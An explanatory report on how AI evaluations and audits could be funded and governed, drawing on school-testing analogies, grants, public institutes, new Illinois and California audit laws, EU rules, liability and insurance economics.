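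AI tests are more vulnerable to losing buyers than PARCC was, because most of the cost of an expert-written test is fixed. Suppose five developers split the cost of a $500,000-a-year test equally, paying $100,000 each. The table shows what happens if each developer leaves once its share exceeds what the test is worth to it.

| Developers still paying | Share of each | Lowest value among them | Result |
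|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $100,000 | $95,000 | One leaves |
| 4 | $125,000 | $110,000 | One leaves |
| 3 | $167,000 | $140,000 | One leaves |
| 2 | $250,000 | $180,000 | One leaves |
| 1 | $500,000 | $250,000 | The test closes |

The five developers together value the test at $775,000, much more than it costs, yet it closes because the fee was $5,000 more than one of them would pay. Charging that developer $90,000 and the one that values the test most $110,000 would have kept all five. To set such fees, the evaluator has to know roughly what the test is worth to each developer, and each has a reason to understate it. Smarter Balanced avoids this problem by basing its fees on enrolment, which anyone can check. An evaluator could use a developer's revenue in the same way.

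### NAEP and PISA

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests a sample of American pupils so that people can compare states and follow changes over time. The federal government pays the full cost, which was about $185 million in 2024. An independent board decides what to test, and the Education Department's statistics office hires contractors, including ETS, to write the questions and run the tests.

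NAEP also helps check the results that states report. A state that chooses its own test and pass mark can report better results by making the test easier or lowering the pass mark. If its NAEP scores stay the same, people have reason to doubt the improvement. A small, independently funded AI test could check developers' own scores in a similar way, without replacing their private tests.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests 15-year-olds. Each government pays a share of the international costs and pays to run the test in its own schools. In 2022, 81 countries and regional economies took part. If they all paid equal shares and one left, the others' payments would rise by 1.25%, compared with 25% in a group of five.

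Both surveys keep some questions secret for years so that they can reuse them to compare results over time. Suppose pupils answer 60% of the questions correctly in one round of a survey and 65% in the next. If 30 questions appear in both rounds and pupils do equally well on them each time, the new questions were probably easier than the ones they replaced. Publishing those 30 questions after the first round would let teachers practise them with pupils and spoil the comparison.

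Reusing test questions is safer with pupils than with AI developers, who can store the questions and profit from a higher score. A pupil who takes NAEP sees only part of the test and gets no individual score, so neither the pupil nor the school gains much if the pupil remembers the questions.

Relying on a single government is also risky. In early 2025 the Trump administration cut NAEP's statistics office to a few employees and cancelled a planned test of 17-year-olds. NAEP's board then dropped several other tests planned up to 2032, including writing, but kept the regular reading and mathematics tests because federal law requires them. The law could not protect the experienced staff who ran the tests.

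### Which arrangements could work for AI

AI customers could share tests more easily than AI developers could. California loses nothing when Oregon uses the same questions, and one hospital loses little when another uses the same medical test. Developers are rivals, and one that contributed questions to a shared pool would have a reason to choose those its own models answer well, so an outside organisation would have to write the questions and keep them secret. Developers might agree most easily on safety tests, such as tests of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, since a disaster caused by one company could lead to stricter rules for all of them.

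A multi-year contract would give an evaluator more secure income, but it must also cover the cost of new questions. Building a $500,000 test and spending $28,000 a month updating it would cost about $2.2 million over five years, or $87,000 a year for each of five buyers. School tests need new questions too, and Smarter Balanced (2026) invited bids in June to expand and refresh its pool of mathematics questions. But new school test questions, like those for medical exams, don't have to keep getting harder.

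Governments would also have to buy AI tests much faster than they buy school tests. California published its latest tender more than 14 months before the contract was due to start, and the previous round took 26 months. FrontierMath's Tier 4 saturated after 14 months. A government could hire an evaluator for several years and order tests as it needed them, but it would then have to judge the evaluator's ability to write good tests in future rather than inspect a finished product.

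California also divides the work between organisations. Smarter Balanced writes the English and mathematics questions, while ETS runs and marks the tests. An AI evaluator that only wrote questions, and had no contract with the developers, would have less reason to favour any of them. But every additional organisation with access to the questions could leak them. The division can also be less complete than it looks. For example, the Sacramento County Office of Education holds California's separate contract for test validity and outreach, but is also an ETS subcontractor.

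California's right to take its questions to another contractor would be easier to copy. If a group of hospitals owned the questions in its medical AI test, it could replace a careless evaluator without paying for a new test. But the owner should not be a company whose models take the test, as the dispute over OpenAI's ownership of FrontierMath showed.

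## Grants, public institutes and legally required testing

Foundations and governments can give grants to build AI tests that nobody would buy. Governments can also fund such tests by running their own testing institutes. In addition, they can pass laws that require AI developers to pay for outside checks. Such laws create paying customers, but the checks those customers buy may be quite different from good tests.

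### What a grant pays for

A grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, supported a pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems with 14 unsolved problems. Epoch AI published each problem with an explanation of why it matters, a precise prompt and a record of AI systems' first attempts. To add more problems, Epoch AI sought money from the users of its answer-checking programs.

Grants for a single test can be small. Epoch AI's two published benchmark donations, of $70,000 and $200,000, would pay for 28 and 80 tasks at APEX's cost per task. General support, such as Epoch AI's much larger funding from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), suits maintenance better because Epoch AI can correct an old test without applying for a new grant, though it can also spend the money on something else.

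Upkeep is harder to fund than a new test because it has no end date. If a test costs $500,000 to build and $28,000 a month to renew, as in the earlier example, a $1 million grant covers the building and about 18 months of renewal. After that, the builder needs another $336,000 every year. To cover this permanently from investments returning 4% a year, a foundation would have to give $8.4 million. Tying that much money to one test would make little sense, since the ability it measures may stop being interesting. The foundation could instead promise three years of renewal, and stop early if the best models all score alike despite the new items.

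### Public institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million. In 2024 the US Congress set aside up to $10 million for what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the government's standards agency. In 2025 the European Commission offered about €9 million in contracts for outside technical help to its AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models. These sums aren't directly comparable, because the British money also covered staff and research, while the European money was only for contractors.

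Public institutes can pay for upkeep as well as new tests. The British institute maintains Inspect, free software for running evaluations. Many evaluators need the same software, and unlike test items, it keeps its value once published. An institute can also keep test items secret without having to sell access to them.

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, proposes in *Benchmarks Matter* that a US government office maintain a portfolio of important benchmarks, especially for security, defence and economic competitiveness, and report regularly to policymakers. The government would also work with outside benchmark builders, much as it already funds AI research through its science and defence agencies. ARC Prize could benefit from this arrangement because it builds benchmarks itself.

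Renewing 20 tests at $336,000 each would cost about $6.7 million a year, excluding the cost of running models. That is a small amount for a national government, but governments can cut such funding quickly, as the 2025 cuts to American school testing show.

### Choosing who develops a test

Thurnherr and colleagues, some of them at Oxford, distinguish four ways to develop an evaluation. A government can develop it alone or with a contractor, a third party can develop it with a grant, or an AI company can develop it itself. They propose nine criteria for choosing among these, which they use first to identify the organisations capable of developing the test and then to identify the suitable ones among them. The main difficulties they consider are conflicts of interest and the information and skills the work requires.

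For a test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, a university without security clearance would probably fail the first step, because it couldn't see the information needed to write realistic questions. A government laboratory, a contractor with clearance and a developer with its own biologists might all pass. The second step might rule out the developer, because a bad result would delay its product.

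The table gives other illustrations and shows who would have to pay once the first version was finished.

| Approach | Possible use | Who pays for upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Government alone | A test that relies on classified weapons research | The agency, from its yearly budget |
| Government and contractor | A realistic cyberattack test that needs secret information and specialist engineers | The government, until the contract ends |
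| Third party with a grant | A public test of medical advice | A new donor or paying customers |
| AI company | A test of how an unreleased model uses the company's own tools | The company, while the test remains useful to it |

Thurnherr and colleagues also want governments to support a market for evaluations through public tools, clear guidelines, accreditation (formal approval of competent evaluators) and introductions between evaluators and AI companies. These measures cost much less than paying for every test. Introductions would probably help small evaluators most, since a good test of unreleased models is useless unless a developer lets its builder run it.

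### What Illinois requires

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Its law, SB 315, applies to companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and, together with their affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year. Each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). These are risks that a model will contribute to a single incident, such as a cyberattack, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

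Each developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must be competent, have technical expertise in the safety of the most advanced models, and follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The law that the Illinois General Assembly passed prohibits either from having a financial interest in the other and prohibits the developer from making payment depend on the result. The developer can still hire a different auditor the following year.

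The auditor has a right to see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. The developer can restrict copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any important failures and assess the developer's internal controls, which are the procedures and responsibilities meant to ensure compliance. The report must also describe the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest.

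Illinois charges each large developer a share of the cost of administering the law. These fees don't pay for audits or tests, but they give the state a way to collect money from the whole industry, which lawmakers could later extend to pay auditors from a common fund.

The new market will probably be small. If eight developers each paid $1.5 million a year for an audit, auditors would earn $12 million. If they spent a tenth of that on writing or checking test items, they could pay for little more than two tests at APEX's cost.

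### Why an audit may not improve a test

An auditor could meet the Illinois requirements without finding out whether the developer's tests are any good. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to give each new model 100 virology questions and to add safeguards if it scores 80% or more. The latest model scores 70%. The auditor confirms that the developer ran the test, recorded the score and had a senior manager approve the release, and reports that the developer complied. But if the answer key is wrong for 25 of the questions, a model that answered every question correctly would score only 75%, so the developer might never have to add the safeguards.

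A thorough auditor could treat the developer's failure to check its answer keys as an internal control weakness, but some auditors might never look at the questions.

The penalties may also discourage ambitious promises. Illinois can fine a developer that breaks its own framework, so a company that promises a second expert review of every item takes a risk that a company with a vaguer framework avoids.

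Other parts of the law may create more regular demand for tests. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments before it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of risks from models it uses internally. If eight developers each released five models a year, they would publish 40 pre-release summaries a year, five times the number of annual audits.

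However, developers can do this testing themselves. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cooley, lists the use of third-party evaluators among the subjects that the framework must cover. The published summary only has to disclose how far these evaluators were involved.

### California's register of auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws that regulate AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations" that can assess AI systems, while AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. AB 1405 doesn't require developers to hire an auditor, and the two laws' sponsors presented SB 813's safety standards as voluntary.

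The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the state until 1 January 2029 to open the register of auditors. From then on, only registered auditors may offer or carry out the audits it covers. They must not audit their own work or have interests that would impair their independence. They also must not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client on the subject of the audit. Each report must state what the auditor couldn't examine. Registration doesn't mean the state endorses an auditor's work. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to correct the problem.

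Several earlier California bills would have required audits. *SB 813* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that a draft of the state's 2025 law on leading AI developers required an annual audit, but the final law does not. Business groups complained that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no comprehensive standards, no system for disciplining auditors and too few resources. The 2026 laws begin to address standards and discipline, but they don't provide for training more experts or guarantee them work.

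SB 813 also changed in the legislature. The June 2026 version covered audits of whether an AI system complied with state law, as well as assessments against an "advanced safety standard" for systems that went well beyond the legal minimum. The committee then proposed describing the minimum standard in terms of internal controls and how well they worked. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that both final laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. This sounds narrower than assessing AI's potential safety risks, which is how the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the bill's purpose.

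The definition could affect who gets the work, because accountants already check companies' internal controls. AB 1405 also treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards. Large accounting firms may therefore find it easier to enter this market than small companies that specialise in testing models. The accounting firms could hire those companies for the technical work, but a client that wants only a check of its procedures has no reason to pay for technical testing.

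### European and federal rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. The Act itself does not require outside evaluators, but developers that sign the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice promise to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff. They can skip the independent evaluators if the model is at least as safe as a similar one already assessed, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none. The second exception could weaken demand while the profession is still small and new evaluators most need customers.

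The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring. Providers of these systems must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the legal requirements, but in many cases they can do it themselves. Vietnam's law creates more direct demand for tests because, according to Cooley, it requires independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and after significant changes.

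In June 2026 two members of the US Congress released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that the bill would require large developers to hire a federally licensed auditor twice a year. The auditor would judge whether the developer's safety framework was adequate and whether the developer was complying with the law. An auditor would find it hard to judge the virology framework in the earlier example without looking at the questions. If such a bill passed, Illinois could accept compliance with it in place of its own requirements, so one thorough audit could satisfy both governments.

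Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants outside testing of powerful models to be compulsory in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could increase the other risks. Regulators could block a model that failed. His proposal would create more demand for tests than the other American ones, because developers couldn't release a model without them. It would also give developers a strong reason to look for easy tests, unless the regulator chose the tests or set strict rules for them.

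### Good tests or cheap reports

A company that must buy a report will usually choose the cheapest one the regulator accepts, unless it benefits from a better one. New York City's law on automated hiring software shows that a legal requirement can create an industry without creating much demand for good tests. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) says that many AI auditing firms exist largely because of this 2021 law, and names Holistic AI, Rocket-Hire and Babl.

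The required audit is a simple calculation. For each group of applicants, the auditor divides the share that the software selects by the share it selects from the most successful group. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's ratio is

0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6

The law sets no minimum ratio, and the calculation doesn't show whether the software chooses good employees. Employers must publish the results, but researchers who checked 391 employers soon after enforcement began found audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such software, but the law largely left employers to decide whether it applied to them.

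The size of the penalty also affects which audit a developer will buy. In Illinois the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Suppose a basic audit costs $200,000 and one that also examines the developer's tests costs $1.2 million. If the thorough audit cut the chance of a $1 million fine from 10% to 2%, it would save the developer an average of $80,000 in fines, far less than the extra $1 million it costs. The fine is large enough to make skipping the basic audit more expensive than buying it, so most developers will probably hire an auditor but have little financial reason to pay for a thorough audit.

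#### Liability

The risk of large lawsuits could make the thorough audit worth buying. If the audit reduced the yearly chance of a $1 billion claim from 0.5% to 0.3%, it would save an average of $2 million a year. SB 315 doesn't give injured people a new right to sue, so this incentive depends on other laws.

Lawsuits can also make developers wary of thorough audits. Cooley warns that audit reports may reveal a company's weaknesses to regulators and become evidence in court. A developer that fears this may prefer an auditor that looks less closely or writes less down. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the first compulsory one. This would bring auditors extra business and let developers fix problems early, but the public might never learn what the trial found.

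#### Standards

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted" standards, and California requires widely recognised ones "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The field still has few agreed rules, so neither requirement excludes much. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that SB 813's proposed seven-member commission couldn't know enough about every use of AI. It preferred established standards bodies, which bring together thousands of experts over many years.

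A process that takes years is too slow to decide which tests developers should use, since FrontierMath's Tier 4 lasted only 14 months. But a standard could set rules that apply to any test, such as a maximum share of wrong answer keys. An auditor could ask experts to solve 100 randomly chosen items from a large test. If 3% of the answer keys were wrong, the chance of finding no errors would be

0.97^100 ≈ 0.05

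Finding no errors would therefore be good evidence that the error rate was below 3%, provided the experts noticed every error in the tasks they checked. At APEX's average of 3.5 hours per task and $81 an hour, the check would cost about $28,000. Without such a rule, a developer could spend a million dollars on an audit and still rely on a faulty test.

California may yet define an adequate audit more precisely. Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) reports that Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on the definition by November 2026. He also asked them whether leading developers should have evaluators permanently inside the company. Requiring eight developers to host four evaluators each, at $500,000 per person, would cost $16 million a year. The evaluators would have steady work and could examine tests as the developer built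 them, but someone would still have to decide who employed them.

#### Accreditation

A regulator could use accreditation to exclude auditors that don't understand AI tests. California's register will collect auditors' credentials, procedures and the basis for their claims of accuracy. This information is useful to clients but is weak evidence of skill. An accreditor could instead give each applicant a benchmark with ten planted errors and approve only applicants that find at least eight. The accreditor would need to plant new errors each round, because applicants would share the old ones.

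Illinois's audits start a year before California's register has to open, and the register covers only audits for compliance with California law. Illinois developers will therefore have to judge for themselves which auditors are competent, unless the state offers more guidance. Strict accreditation would limit the number of approved auditors, which would raise prices and give each developer less choice.

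#### Publication

Publishing an audit report gives the auditor a reason to protect its reputation with people other than its client. In Illinois, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The required description of methods may show whether the auditor examined the tests or only the records of their use. But the developer makes the redactions, for reasons such as trade secrets and security, and the state receives the same redacted version. AB 1405 requires auditors to give their reports to the client but not to the public.

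Under Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, evaluators would publish reviews under their own names, so any careless mistakes would be publicly attributable to them. They would state whether they agreed with the developer's conclusions and whether its redactions were appropriate, and would generally be free to criticise the developer's conduct. Anthropic also suggests that the government or a shared fund pay the evaluators.

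### Insurers

Insurers have a direct reason to want valid tests, because they may lose money if they misjudge a risk. Some already link cover to test results. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering insurance through Lloyd's of London that can pay out when an AI product performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment. The AI Underwriting Company combines insurance for AI agents with an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1.

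To see how much a test could be worth to insurers and their customers, suppose an insurer covers 100 AI medical assistants. Half have a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 million claim, and the other half have a 5% chance. The expected cost is $20,000 a year for each safer product and $100,000 for each riskier one. An insurer that can't tell them apart must charge at least the average of $60,000, and the makers of the safer products may decide to go without cover. A test that separated the two groups could save the makers of the 50 safer products up to $40,000 a year each, or $2 million in total, which would pay for four tests at APEX's cost.

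But the insurer needs evidence that the test predicts claims. In its first year, the insurer would expect 0.5 claims from the safer group and 2.5 from the riskier one, too few to show whether the test had sorted the products correctly. With 1,000 products in each group, it would expect 10 and 50 claims, a clear difference. A new insurer might need many years to collect this much data. By then, most of the products would probably run on newer models, and the test might be saturated.

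Until it has such evidence, an insurer can protect itself more cheaply by limiting its payments or excluding certain kinds of harm. An insurer that will pay at most $5 million has no reason to find out whether a disaster would cost $50 million or $1 billion. Insurers are therefore more likely to pay for tests for failures that cause frequent, modest losses, such as a customer-service agent promising refunds it shouldn't, than for tests of the catastrophic risks that the Illinois law covers.
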